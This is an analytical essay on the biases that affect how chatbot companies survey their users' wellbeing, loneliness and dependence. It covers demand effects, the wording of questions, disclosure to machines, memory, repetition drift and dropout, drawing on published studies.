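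Supporting the hypothesis was hard for those respondents, though, because each saw only one version of a scenario, such as a hostile country that was or wasn't a democracy, and had to work out how people who saw the other version would answer. Pleasing a chatbot company is easier, because a user only has to choose a higher number.

### How far answers move

De Quidt and colleagues collected the largest set of measurements, in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people. The eleven tasks included sharing money with a stranger and deciding how much to invest. To send a weak signal, the researchers told one group that they expected people who saw these instructions to choose more than they normally would, and told another group that they expected less. The two groups' choices differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, ranging from roughly 0 to 0.29 across tasks. To send a strong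 signal, the researchers asked for the higher or lower choice as a favour, and the average difference was 0.6 standard deviations, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06.

On a life satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 2 points, those averages would be about 0.26 and 1.2 points. They measure gaps between groups that the researchers pushed in opposite directions, so a push in one direction should usually move answers less.

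Other online experiments have found no evidence that people give the answers they think researchers want. Telling people the hypothesis did not strengthen Mummolo and Peterson's results. In one experiment it made people slightly less likely to confirm the hypothesis, but the effect did not recur when the researchers repeated the experiment. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) covered 2,254 people who played a money-sharing game, judged a moral dilemma or went through an exercise meant to change their attitude to a group. Learning the hypothesis changed what they thought the study was about but not how they answered.

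*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, responses shifted 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). But the results varied so much that a new one could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.46 standard deviations against the hypothesis to 0.89 towards it. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread the meta-analysis estimated, about a quarter of them run against the hypothesis.

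These findings are compatible, partly because the researchers measured different things. Mummolo and Peterson tested whether knowing the hypothesis changed the difference between answers to two versions of a scenario, so they would have missed an effect that raised every answer by the same amount. De Quidt and colleagues compared the answers themselves. Their comparison is closer to the situation of a company that publishes its users' average life satisfaction, because the company has no second version to subtract.

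Inattention also makes demand effects look smaller. If stating the hypothesis makes only one more person in five aware of it, a shift of 0.5 standard deviations among those people will appear as a shift of 0.1 across the whole sample. Chatbot users could be more attentive than paid survey respondents, since they have just been absorbed in the conversation where the question appears, but they could also be in a hurry to dismiss the question.

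The strength of the cue and the setting also matter. According to *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, earlier researchers had found demand effects consistently only in small, in-person groups of students, and when the cues were especially pronounced. A check-in with the heading "Help us show how our assistant changes lives" would be a pronounced cue, much like the request for a favour.

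Orne suspected that very obvious cues would backfire, because people who became fully aware of the researcher's expectations would "lean over backwards to be honest". This looks wrong as a general rule, because the request for a favour was far more obvious than the weak signal and moved answers more than four times as far. Still, given the negative results in the meta-analysis, Orne may have been right about some people or situations.

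More recently, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) reviewed the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and concluded that the potential impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it. That seems fair for an experiment with randomly assigned groups. A chatbot company that surveys its own customers has less protection, because users can easily tell which answer would please it and it often has no comparison group. None of the large online experiments asked people how their lives were going, so any figure for a wellbeing rating is a guess. For a neutrally worded question, a shift of between 0 and 0.2 standard deviations, or up to 0.4 points, would be consistent with this evidence.

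### The sponsor's name and the wording

Changing who appears to run an academic survey has made little difference. White and colleagues, whose work Mummolo and Peterson discuss, varied the apparent race and gender of the researcher in a consent form and found no discernible effect on their results. Researchers have also presented online surveys as run by either a university or a marketing firm, and found no evidence that the sponsor affected demand effects, socially desirable answers or carelessness.

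This should reassure companies only a little, because the respondents were not judging the university or the marketing firm, and neither had an obvious stake in their answers. A chatbot company that asks whether its chatbot has made people less lonely is asking about its own product and has an obvious stake in the answer.

Wording has a clearer effect. Dunsch, Evans and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,200 patients in Nigeria to one of two versions of a survey about their health care (*Bias in patient satisfaction surveys*, 2018). In one version, patients agreed or disagreed with the standard positive statements, and in the other, the statements were negative. When the statements were positive, 95% of patients expressed satisfaction, compared with 87% when they were negative. The negative wording raised the share of patients who were not satisfied from 5% to 13%, so a clinic looking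 for its unhappy patients would have found more than twice as many.

The patients may have taken the positive statements as a sign of what the clinic hoped to hear, or some of them may agree with nearly anything. Suppose that 8% of patients agree with every statement and the rest answer honestly. This would produce the gap between 95% and 87%. If those 8% are as satisfied as everyone else, true satisfaction is close to the 95% found with the positive wording. If they are all dissatisfied, it is 87%. The experiment shows that wording affects the answers, but not which wording is more accurate.

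The same problem would arise if a company asked its users to agree or disagree that "this assistant has made me feel less lonely". Asking whether they feel more lonely, less lonely or about the same would avoid giving them a statement to agree with.

### Putting bounds on the effect

A company cannot stop its users from guessing. It can, however, deliberately push their guesses in both directions and see how far the answers follow. De Quidt and colleagues designed their signals for this purpose. Before the life satisfaction question, one randomly chosen group of users would read that the researchers expect people who see this message to give a higher rating than they normally would. Another group would read the same message with "lower" in place of "higher". Both messages can be truthful, because the researchers do expect each group to move in the direction of its own message. Then, under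 assumptions that need checking:

**average after "lower" message ≤ demand-free average ≤ average after "higher" message**

The demand-free average is the average rating the company would get if nobody's answer depended on what they thought the company wanted. Here is an invented example with 2,000 people in each cell.

| Average life satisfaction, 0–10 | "Lower" message | No message | "Higher" message |
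|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Heavy users | 6.9 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

The demand-free average is between 6.6 and 6.8 for light users and between 6.9 and 7.4 for heavy users. In the ordinary survey, without a message, heavy users score 0.5 points higher. To find the smallest gap that demand effects leave possible, the company takes the lowest value for heavy users and the highest for light users. The largest possible gap comes from doing the reverse:

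**6.9 − 6.8 ≤ demand-free gap ≤ 7.4 − 6.6**

So the gap is between 0.1 and 0.8 points. Guesses about the company's hopes could account for most, but not quite all, of the reported difference. That conclusion is shaky because, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the lower limit has a standard error of about 0.06.

The method can also produce a firm result. When de Quidt and colleagues tested whether pay made people work harder at pressing keys, they put the effect between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations using weak messages, and between 0.23 and 1.21 using strong ones. Even the wider range excluded zero.

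In the invented table, the messages move heavy users' ratings by 0.5 points and light users' by only 0.2. We can't conclude from this that heavy users also exaggerate more in the ordinary survey. We could if the two groups differed only in how much they wanted to please the company, but they may also differ in what they already think it wants.

### Where the bounds could fail

The method assumes that, on average, people do not do the opposite of what the message suggests. Only 5% of the workers did so, but they were playing money games for researchers they would never meet. A user who is attached to an assistant may take "we expect lower ratings" as an attack on it and give a higher rating to defend it. If enough users react this way, the average rating after the "lower" message will be too high to serve as a lower limit. Asking the same people before and after the message would show how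 many defy it.

The message must also be at least as convincing as the cues that users have already picked up. In the model of de Quidt and colleagues, a guess *s* from the survey's own cues and a message of strength *m* combine as follows:

***g* = (*s* + *m*) / (1 + *s* × *m*)**

Suppose attached users are already fairly sure that the company wants high ratings, so *s* is 0.8, and they only half believe the message. For the "lower" message, *m* is then −0.5 and their combined guess is 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5, which means they still think the company wants a high rating. If their honest average is 6.5 and *r* is 0.4 points, they will average 6.7 after the "lower" message and about 6.9 after the "higher" one. These two averages were supposed to be bounds on the honest average, but both are above it.

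De Quidt and colleagues warn that the method fails when participants are used to second-guessing what researchers want. This is a serious risk for a company, because customers may well not believe that a business expects them to report lower wellbeing.

Finally, the message must change only what people think the researchers expect. A lonely user who reads that people are likely to rate their lives lower may start to worry about her own life and honestly rate it lower. Users who read the opposite may feel a little better. The bounds would then include real changes in mood as well as changes in how users report it.

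Even if all these assumptions hold, the bounds cover only the effect of users' guesses about what the company wants. Politeness towards the assistant could raise every average in the table by the same amount, and the messages would not reveal it.

### Loyal users and sceptical ones

Users who think about what a chatbot company wants will probably conclude that it wants high ratings. They may also have heard what other people think of chatbots. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for support with loneliness, depression or stress.

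| Opinion of chatbots as support | For loneliness | For depression | For stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do more to hurt | 39% | 36% | 29% |
| They do more to help | 19% | 17% | 22% |
| They do neither | 14% | 14% | 18% |
| Not sure | 27% | 33% | 31% |

Among people who took a side on loneliness, about two in three said that chatbots do more harm than good. These are opinions about other people's use, so they don't show whether chatbots harm anyone, but they suggest what a lonely user might expect to hear if she told an acquaintance about her evenings with an assistant. A user who answers the company's survey may therefore have in mind both the answer the company would like and the answer the public would predict.

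A loyal user may defend the product in her answers. If she believes that critics will use a poor result to argue for restrictions, she has a reason to overstate her wellbeing and the assistant's part in it. She may do this even when a university runs the survey, especially if she suspects that it is looking for harm. Another user may try to make the product look bad because she resents the company or has come to share the critics' view. A third may like the assistant but rate it lower to avoid looking infatuated, much as Orne's students overcorrected in trying to be honest.

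The answer that seems expected also varies between groups. Among adults under 30, 49% told Pew that chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 23% said they do more to help. Younger adults are also more likely than older ones to use chatbots for emotional support, so many of them may be doing something that their friends think is bad for people. Asian adults, whom Pew interviewed only in English, leaned the other way, with 37% saying that chatbots help and 25% saying that they hurt. Among people aged 65 and over, 40% were not sure, and users who don't know what others think have no public opinion to defend themselves against or go along with.

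When users bias their answers in opposite directions, the overall average can be accurate even though comparisons between groups are badly wrong. Suppose half of a company's respondents are heavy users who defend the assistant by adding 0.3 points to their life satisfaction, and half are light users who subtract 0.3 to show their independence. The overall average is still correct, but the gap between heavy and light users is 0.6 points too wide. To detect this, the company could end its survey by asking respondents what they think it hopes to find and whether they would like it to succeed. It could then check whether the heavy users' advantage shrinks among respondents who have no idea what it hopes to find, or no preference.

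## What users will admit to a machine and to the company behind it

The user with the landlord letter might tell a census worker that life is fine, then admit to a chatbot the same evening that she has hardly slept since her divorce. The chatbot won't gossip about her or look disappointed. If people are franker with a machine than with a person, they will report lower wellbeing to an assistant than to a human interviewer, and the lower ratings will be more accurate. This frankness would counteract politeness, which pushes ratings up.

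People hide embarrassing things in surveys. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, cite research in which smoking rates from surveys were up to 9 percentage points lower than those from biological tests. Interviewers are part of the problem. Gnambs and Kaspar also cite seven studies in which people typically reported using illegal drugs about 1.3 times as often when they filled in the questionnaire themselves as when an interviewer asked the questions.

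No biological test exists for life satisfaction, so when ratings differ between kinds of interview, researchers can't check which is right. *Happy Talk* (Dolan and Kavetsos, 2016) compared telephone and face-to-face interviews in Britain's Annual Population Survey and found that people reported higher wellbeing by telephone. The survey did not assign people to the two kinds of interview at random, so some of the gap may reflect who answered each way. Both also had a human interviewer, so the result can't show how people answer a machine. But it counts against the idea that distance alone makes people candid. People may find it easier to claim to be cheerful when the interviewer can't see their face.

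### When people believe nobody is listening

In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested whether people worry less about an interviewer they believe is automatic. An animated figure on a screen interviewed each participant aloud about things like sleep, and nodded or offered sympathy. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that software controlled the figure, and told the other that a colleague in another room controlled it like a puppet and could see and hear them. In each group, a hidden person actually controlled the figure for some participants, and software controlled it for the rest.

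The results depended on who people believed was controlling the interviewer, not on who actually was. People who believed software was in control were less afraid of the interviewer's judgment, scoring 16.5 on a questionnaire compared with 18.6 for those who believed a person was. They also made less effort to look good, by 0.37 standard deviations. The paper reports the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its test statistic implies only about 0.39.

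The researchers recruited 239 people but analysed 154, partly because they excluded everyone who had not believed what they were told about the figure. Excluding them weakens the random assignment, because people who doubt that a machine can hold a conversation may differ from people who doubt that someone is listening next door.

The questionnaires measured how people felt about opening up, not how much they revealed. Lucas and several of the same researchers studied disclosure itself in a journal article that year. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) reports that people in that experiment gave more personal details when they thought the interviewer was automatic. USC Today, the university's news site, described the participants as more honest about their symptoms. That is a reasonable inference, but people can reveal more without being more accurate, especially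 to a sympathetic listener.

Both groups talked to the same machine and differed only in whether they thought a person was watching. One participant who had heard about the colleague next door complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." A chatbot user who suspects that employees read her conversations is in much the same position.

Aharoni and Fridlund also varied only what people believed. Their 40 students all heard the same distorted recording of a man's voice in a mock job interview. Those who thought it was a live person smiled on 13% of the questions, compared with 8% among those who thought it was a computer, and filled silences on 47%, compared with 28%. Afterwards, the two groups reported similar levels of happiness, sadness and anxiety.

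An interviewer's identity may therefore affect people's manners more than the feelings they report, but the evidence is weak. With 20 students per group, a difference had to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be significant. Both groups also reported their feelings on a form that a human experimenter gave them, not to the interviewer.

### Computers and paper forms

Many studies have compared answers to the same questionnaire on a computer and on paper. Gnambs and Kaspar combined 460 results from 48 samples, with about 125,000 people. People admitted to sensitive behaviour 1.19 times as often on a computer (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.28), so if 10% admitted to something on paper, about 12% would do so on a screen. The ratio was highest for sexual behaviour, at 1.29. For abuse and suicide attempts, the topics closest to distress, it was 1.07 and not clearly different from 1.

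Two other meta-analyses found almost no difference. Dodou and de Winter (2014), in *Social desirability is the same in offline, online, and paper surveys*, looked at questionnaires that measure how hard people try to make a good impression. Across 16,700 people, the average difference between computer and paper was close to zero. The older studies tended to be smaller, so some of the large differences they reported may have been due to chance. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* also covered questionnaires about personality and psychological symptoms, and found an overall difference of 0.01.

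These results are consistent with each other if people mainly conceal particular acts. People who admit to using cocaine reveal something that others could use against them, but they reveal much less by rating their life satisfaction 6 instead of 7. An ordinary form on a screen should therefore produce about the same average life satisfaction rating as one on paper, and any extra candour towards a chatbot would have to come from the conversation.

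Humanlike cues barely affect how hard people try to make a good impression, and they don't seem to affect what people admit either. In *Social Presence in Web Surveys*, Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger counted how many of seven embarrassing things, such as having used cocaine, each of 3,047 web users admitted. The average was between 3.2 and 3.3, whether or not the survey showed a researcher's photograph or addressed people by name. But a chatbot is a much stronger humanlike cue than a photograph, because it can respond to what someone has just confessed.

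### The company behind the chatbot

The experiments on animated interviewers promised people anonymity, but chatbot users often have much less of it. If the user with the landlord letter is logged in when the question appears, the company may be able to link her answer to her email address, payment details and months of conversation, so she may reasonably wonder who will see it.

She may also worry about what a low rating will lead to. It might set off a safety system, so that the assistant starts recommending a helpline when she wanted to talk. If she uses a work account, she may fear that her employer can read what she writes. These fears can change her answer even if they are wrong. If she hides her distress because of them, her rating will be too high, just as it would be if she were being polite.

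Gnambs and Kaspar left out surveys that identified their respondents, because earlier research indicated that computers encourage disclosure only when people are anonymous. The increase in disclosure they found may therefore disappear when respondents are identified, which is the situation that interests a chatbot company.

The clearest evidence on how feared consequences affect people's answers comes from soldiers. After a deployment, American service members fill in a health questionnaire that goes into their military records. They have reason to deny symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), since they may expect a positive answer to affect future postings or security clearances. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Warner and colleagues in which soldiers who answered anonymously reported mental health symptoms two to four times as often as the official results showed.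 But these soldiers had volunteered for the anonymous version and may have been more troubled to begin with.

Lucas and colleagues then tested whether people would disclose more to an animated interviewer than on an anonymous form. They asked about three core symptoms of PTSD, including nightmares and being constantly on guard. The table shows the average number of these symptoms that people reported.

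| Group | Official form | Anonymous form | Animated interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 National Guard members | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| 126 service members and veterans | not used | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| Those of the 126 with milder symptoms | not used | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Those of the 126 with more severe symptoms | not used | 1.95 | 1.92 |

The gap between the two forms was tiny, but a study of 24 people could easily miss a real effect of anonymity. The interviewer's advantage was significant in the first group but not quite in the second (*p* = 0.08). The advantage was clear among people with milder symptoms, whom a company would also find hardest to identify from a form.

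Lucas and colleagues credited the interviewer's ability to build rapport, but other explanations are possible. Everyone filled in the anonymous form before the interview, which may have helped them remember more. They also answered the interviewer in their own words, which two coders then turned into yes or no, and a minute of talk about sleeping badly gives coders more to count than a ticked box. Whatever the reason, the researchers had told everyone that nobody would watch the interview and that the recording would stay within the team. A commercial assistant may be just as sympathetic but unable to promise that.

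### Chatbots that remember

Some chatbots now carry information from one conversation to the next. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested how this affects people's willingness to open up. Their 127 participants each had two short chats, about a day apart, with a chatbot built partly on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One chat was about loneliness and lost relationships, and the other was about harmless topics like books and cooking. The chatbot introduced itself to about half of the participants as a friendly stranger that would forget everything. It introduced itself to the others as a companion that would remember, and on the second day it showed them the first day's conversation.

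When the subject was loneliness, people felt more comfortable with the forgetful stranger than with the companion, averaging 5.98 and 5.54 on a seven-point scale, a difference of nearly 0.4 standard deviations. Most of the difference came from people whom the chatbot asked about loneliness on the first day, who averaged about 5.9 with the stranger and 5.2 with the companion. People who had a harmless first chat were almost as comfortable with the companion as with the stranger. One person who had talked about books first thought that starting with loneliness might have made them less open.

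These results suggest that memory makes people uneasy with a chatbot they have just met, and that familiarity may remove the unease, so someone who has talked to an assistant every night for a year might not mind that it remembers her. But the experiment can't show that people gave different answers. Participants rated themselves about equally honest in both conditions, but few people admit to dishonesty. Their messages about loneliness averaged 86 words to the stranger and 73 to the companion, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers did not read the messages.

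The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of storing data, because the stranger and the companion differed in the relationship they offered as well as in what they claimed to remember. The researchers logged both kinds of conversation, so participants were reacting to a promise about memory rather than to a real difference in storage. A company could make the same promise about a wellbeing question, but a user who doesn't trust the company may not believe it.

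It is also unclear whether an AI interviewer gets franker answers than a form. Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*, cite experiments in which survey chatbots elicited more disclosure and better answers than ordinary open-ended questions. Their own study of 64 people compared four styles of follow-up question, all asked by a chatbot, so it didn't compare a chatbot with a form. Longer and more personal answers are useful for understanding loneliness, but they don't tell us whether the same people would rate their wellbeing lower to a chatbot than on a form. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to rate their life satisfaction either in a chat with a language model or on a form.

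### Admitting to dependence

Answers to questions about dependence on the assistant may be embarrassing, and they go to the company that makes it. A user who says she can't stop talking to the chatbot might expect the company to limit her use or make the assistant more distant. If she values those conversations, she has a good reason to say her use is under control.

In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, but even they tended to disagree with the statements in existing questionnaires about AI dependence. Their median answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 on a four-point scale, and their median answer to a statement about being emotionally dependent was the lowest of five options.

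Milton and colleagues attributed the mismatch to the questionnaires, which draw heavily on clinical ideas about addiction. Their participants used "dependence" to mean something more ordinary, such as turning to a chatbot first for every question or letting it do their schoolwork. This explanation is plausible, and a general wish to hide dependence can't easily explain the mismatch, because the participants had just admitted to being dependent. But they may have been willing to admit only to forms of dependence that seemed respectable. A student may find it easier to say that she uses a chatbot to pass a maths course, as many students do, than that she needs it to feel better after an argument, which she may think is unusual. The study did not vary who asked the questions, so it can't show how much embarrassment contributed.

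Wording could even reverse the bias. "I rely too much on this assistant" admits a problem, whereas "I couldn't manage without this assistant" also compliments the product. Politeness would make people more likely to agree with the second statement, and so might pride in how much work they get done with AI. A company that used only the second statement could find high levels of reported dependence without knowing how many users had meant their agreement as praise.

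Concealment distorts comparisons most when heavy users of the assistant conceal more than light users do. Suppose that 20% of heavy users and 5% of light users are dependent. If 40% of the dependent heavy users deny it, but only 10% of the dependent light users do, the measured rates will be 12% and 4.5%, and the gap between the groups will shrink from 15 percentage points to 7.5. A company that looked only at the survey would think the link between heavy use and dependence was half as strong as it is.

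### Which way the answers should move

Whether users answer a chatbot more or less candidly depends on what the chatbot is compared with. The table shows the likely direction of the difference when an assistant asks in a chat that the company can link to the user's account.

| Question | Compared with a human interviewer | Compared with an anonymous form |
|---|---|---|
| Current mood | Slightly lower ratings | Little difference, or slightly higher ratings |
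| Loneliness | More people admit to it | Fewer people admit to it |
| Dependence on the assistant | Unclear | Fewer people admit to it |

Mood ratings should differ least from those given on an anonymous form. A bad afternoon is nothing to be ashamed of, and admitting to one has few consequences, so users gain little by hiding it. The remaining difference comes mostly from politeness towards an assistant that has just been helpful, which would raise ratings a little.

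Loneliness carries more stigma, and users should find it easier to admit when no human is listening. They would probably find it easier still on an anonymous form. This second prediction is less certain, because the soldiers disclosed more to an animated interviewer than on an anonymous form. It should also fail for users who have already told the assistant how lonely they are, since they have little left to hide.

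When users are asked whether they rely too much on a chatbot, a human interviewer may seem more judgmental than the chatbot, but the chatbot's company has more power over their access to it, which they don't want to lose. Either could get the franker answer. An anonymous survey from an outside body avoids both problems, so a company that asks the question inside its product will probably undercount the users who rely on it too much.

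## Scores that drift when the same question is repeated

Suppose that every Monday the assistant now asks the user with the landlord letter how lonely she feels, on a scale from 0 to 10. She answers 6 the first time and 5 every week after that. She may have become less lonely, or the drop may be a repetition shift, in which she has only worked out what she means by a 5 and got used to tapping it.

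Researchers have noticed for more than 50 years that people report fewer symptoms and less distress on surveys after their first. A company testing whether its product helps users could mistake this drop for an effect of the product.

### The first answer

Ordinary follow-up data can't show whether the fall is real, because people's lives change between surveys. To address this, Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (2018), in *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, gave people different start dates, mostly at random. On a given day, some participants were answering for the first time and others had answered before. Because they were assigned mostly at random, the two groups should have felt much the same.

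In the first of four experiments, 436 law graduates preparing for a state bar exam took part with their partners. Most couples filled in a diary twice a day for 44 days, starting five weeks before the exam. Others answered the same questions for the first time two weeks before, the day before or a week after the exam. Although most of the graduates were on holiday a week after the exam, those answering for the first time then rated their morning anxiety 0.84 standard deviations higher than the diary keepers did. Only about two dozen graduates were in this first-time group, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The day before the exam, newcomers and diary keepers were about equally anxious.

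The second experiment followed 246 students before a science exam. Newcomers reported more anxiety in the morning, by 0.56 standard deviations, but not in the evening. The third is closer to a company's survey, because its 870 students answered questions about college life in general every two months. Its effects on students' reports about themselves were smaller, between 0.15 and 0.29 standard deviations. The median effects in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.34 and 0.16. The effect was generally larger for negative moods and physical symptoms than for positive moods.

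Effects of this size can badly distort estimates of change. Students' physical symptoms fell by 0.18 standard deviations from the day before the science exam to the day after. Shrout and colleagues calculated that if the earlier report had been the students' first, the fall would have looked nearly three times as large.

### Too high at first, or too low later?

Researchers used to call this pattern an attenuation effect, which implies that the later answers are too low. Shrout and colleagues argued that the first answer is too high and named the pattern initial elevation bias. Their diary keepers' morning anxiety fell by 0.47 standard deviations between the first day and the same weekday a week later, even though an exam was getting closer. Anxiety then rose until the exam and dropped afterward, as expected.

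The argument is plausible but not conclusive. If people understated their anxiety by half a point on every day after the first, their answers would still rise before the exam and fall after it. The diary shows that later answers follow changes in anxiety, but without an independent measure of how anxious these people were, nobody can tell whether the answers are at the right level.

The dispute matters little to a company tracking change, because comparing a first answer with a later one exaggerates the improvement either way. It matters more for measuring how lonely users are at a given time. A one-off survey overstates loneliness if first answers are too high, and a long series of check-ins understates it if later answers are too low.

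A third possibility is that answering questions makes people feel better, in which case the fall would be real. Shrout and colleagues tested this by having some students rate their roommates' distress. First ratings of roommates were also higher, by 0.13 standard deviations, even though being rated by someone else is unlikely to make a person feel better. But Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Bias in Self-Reports* that people judge others' feelings partly by their own. A rater who had become calmer might therefore have rated the roommate as calmer too.

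### Larger samples and smaller effects

Anvari and colleagues ran three experiments with 5,285 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each, they recruited everyone on the same day, then surveyed one randomly chosen group twice and the other only on the second date. Comparing the two groups' answers on that second date is the simplest way to detect a shift caused by repeating the questions.

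In the first experiment, the surveys were a day apart. People answering for the first time rated their anxiety at 2.36 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.02 for those answering again, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. Vigour hardly differed. In the third experiment, where the surveys were two weeks apart and asked about symptoms over the previous fortnight, the differences were only 0.12 standard deviations for anxiety symptoms and 0.13 for depression.

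The second experiment tested whether taking a survey calms people. The twice-surveyed group rated their serenity on both days but their anxiety only on the second day. If the first survey had calmed them, they should have been more serene and less anxious than people surveyed for the first time that day, but they were neither.

Arslan, Reitz and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no elevation. *Routinely randomise the display and order of items* analysed the online diaries of 1,259 women, who answered for up to 70 days. Each day the software chose at random which questions to show, so a woman might not see "I felt lonely" until she had been answering other questions for several days. The first time a question appeared, answers differed from later ones by at most 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 4. But this comparison would miss an elevation caused by starting a survey rather than by seeing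 a question for the first time. The women did seem lonelier when they signed up than they did later, but the researchers couldn't tell whether lonely women had been more likely to join or whether the diary had helped them.

*Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* (2022) combined seven experience-sampling studies and found no reliable initial elevation in negative feelings. Its combined effects ranged from −0.05 to 0.14 standard deviations. Anvari and colleagues objected that the studies compared the same people over time, so real changes in mood could have hidden an elevation. That objection is fair, but such changes could also have produced a false elevation.

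For negative feelings, scores could therefore plausibly drift by 0 to about 0.3 standard deviations, with the lower half of that range more likely when the question covers the past week or two. On a loneliness scale with a standard deviation of 2 points, that is up to about 0.6 points.

First-answer elevation should matter most when a company surveys people once before they use a product and once after, because one of the two answers is always the first. Webb, Hilt and colleagues (2025) reanalysed four trials of meditation apps, with 412 people in all, in *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change*. Rumination, or dwelling on negative thoughts, fell by 0.77 standard deviations on before-and-after questionnaires but by only 0.17 on repeated phone prompts. Elevation may explain some of that gap but probably not all. The questionnaires also showed a larger difference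 between the meditation and control groups, 0.37 compared with 0.14, and elevation should largely cancel out in that comparison because both groups filled them in twice.

### Life satisfaction in household panels

In national household surveys, people also tend to report higher life satisfaction the first time they are asked than they do later. Repeating the question would make users seem less satisfied with their lives over time, even as the same users seemed to become less lonely.

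The evidence comes from panels, which interview the same people year after year. Survey researchers call the effect of earlier interviews on later answers panel conditioning. When a panel adds new households, researchers can compare newcomers with experienced members in the same year. Van Landeghem (2014) made this comparison in *A Test Based on Panel Refreshments for Panel Conditioning*, using German and Swiss panels that ask people to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. After adjustment for characteristics such as age, education and employment, newcomers scored higher than experienced members by 0.34 to 0.51 points in western Germany, 0.40 to 0.74 in eastern Germany and 0.18 in Switzerland.

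Van Landeghem also followed people who gave at least five interviews in a row. The table shows how much higher their ratings were than those of people who had answered six times or more.

| Interview | Western Germany | Eastern Germany | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Second | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Third | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Fourth | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Fifth | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

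In Germany the drift continued well beyond the second interview, so it isn't only something odd about the first answer. It is also unlikely to reflect a real national decline, because far fewer people in the German panel chose 9 or 10 by the end of its first four years, while new samples of people who were asked almost the same question in that period showed no such change.

The drift is smaller in Australia's household panel, where average life satisfaction fell by 0.15 points over ten yearly interviews. The spread of answers changed more, with 19.3% of people giving the maximum score of 10 in their first interview and only 10.2% in their tenth. Scores on a mental health questionnaire that people filled in themselves didn't fall.

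A randomised test on Prolific in 2023 found no drift. Among 3,329 people, those rating their life satisfaction for the first time averaged 6.22, and those who had rated it two weeks earlier averaged 6.23. The 95% confidence interval excluded differences of more than about 0.16 points. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the panels provide, but the typical participant had already completed hundreds of studies and may have rated their life satisfaction many times before. Chatbot users also answer on a screen without an interviewer, but they have had less practice, like new panel members. A reasonable guess for them is a drift of between 0 and −0.2 points over the first few check-ins. The invented example of a company that surveys its users in January and July assumed that repetition raised life satisfaction scores by 0.1 points. A more realistic drift would lower them and offset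 some of the false gain from growing fondness.

### Why answers drift

The simplest explanation is that people learn to use the scale. A user who rates her life a 10 in January can't give a higher score if February is better, so she may hold back the top score from then on. This fits the Australian data, in which extreme answers became rarer while the average barely changed.

People may also change their standards. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, describe a 1996 study by Knowles and colleagues in which people who were repeatedly asked about anxiety raised their threshold for calling themselves anxious. Something similar could happen with loneliness. The first time the assistant asks how lonely she is, a user may think of her divorce and the whole past year. By the fourth weekly check-in, she may take the question to mean whether this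 week was lonelier than the last.

The fourth experiment by Shrout and colleagues suggests that practice in one survey can carry over to the next. They told some students that a study of exam preparation was temporarily full and offered them a week-long health diary run by another researcher. Students who accepted showed no elevation when they later began the exam diary, whereas those who declined did. However, the groups had only 44 and 22 people, and the students had chosen which to join. Anvari and colleagues' second experiment and the women's diaries give conflicting evidence on whether elevation depends on having seen the particular question before.

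Users may put in less effort as a question is repeated. In a study of 706 American adults that Stone and colleagues describe, the time people took to answer fell by 32% over one week of prompts. In another study, the share of suspiciously fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts. Tired respondents may tap the middle of the scale, which would make contented users look lonelier and very lonely users look less lonely. But fast answers aren't necessarily careless. The women in the diary study took about five seconds per question on the first day and about half that after a month, and their average answers showed no strong trend.

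Growing trust in the asker could explain the drift in life satisfaction. People may put on a brave face for an interviewer they have just met and be more honest with one they know. Van Landeghem, citing work by Chadi, mentions that people may come to interact differently with their interviewer. The drift is smaller in Switzerland, where interviews take place by telephone, but the Swiss panel also didn't ask about life satisfaction until its second year, when members already had some practice. Trust can't easily explain why reports of anxiety fall, since people who became more honest would report more anxiety. If trust does make people more honest, users who come to trust an assistant could report more loneliness while their lives stay the same.

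### People who stop answering

Dropout can also change the average. If three users rate their loneliness 2, 4 and 9 every week and the third deletes the app, the average drops from 5 to 3, although she may be just as lonely as before.

Dropout is a worse problem for a prompt inside a product than for a survey by post or email. Researchers can write to someone who has moved house, but a chatbot can't question people who have stopped opening it. People the assistant has failed to help have good reason to leave, so the company then hears only from users it has suited better. Even a survey with a planned follow-up can lose most of its respondents. In Anthropic's survey, 28% answered the second time.

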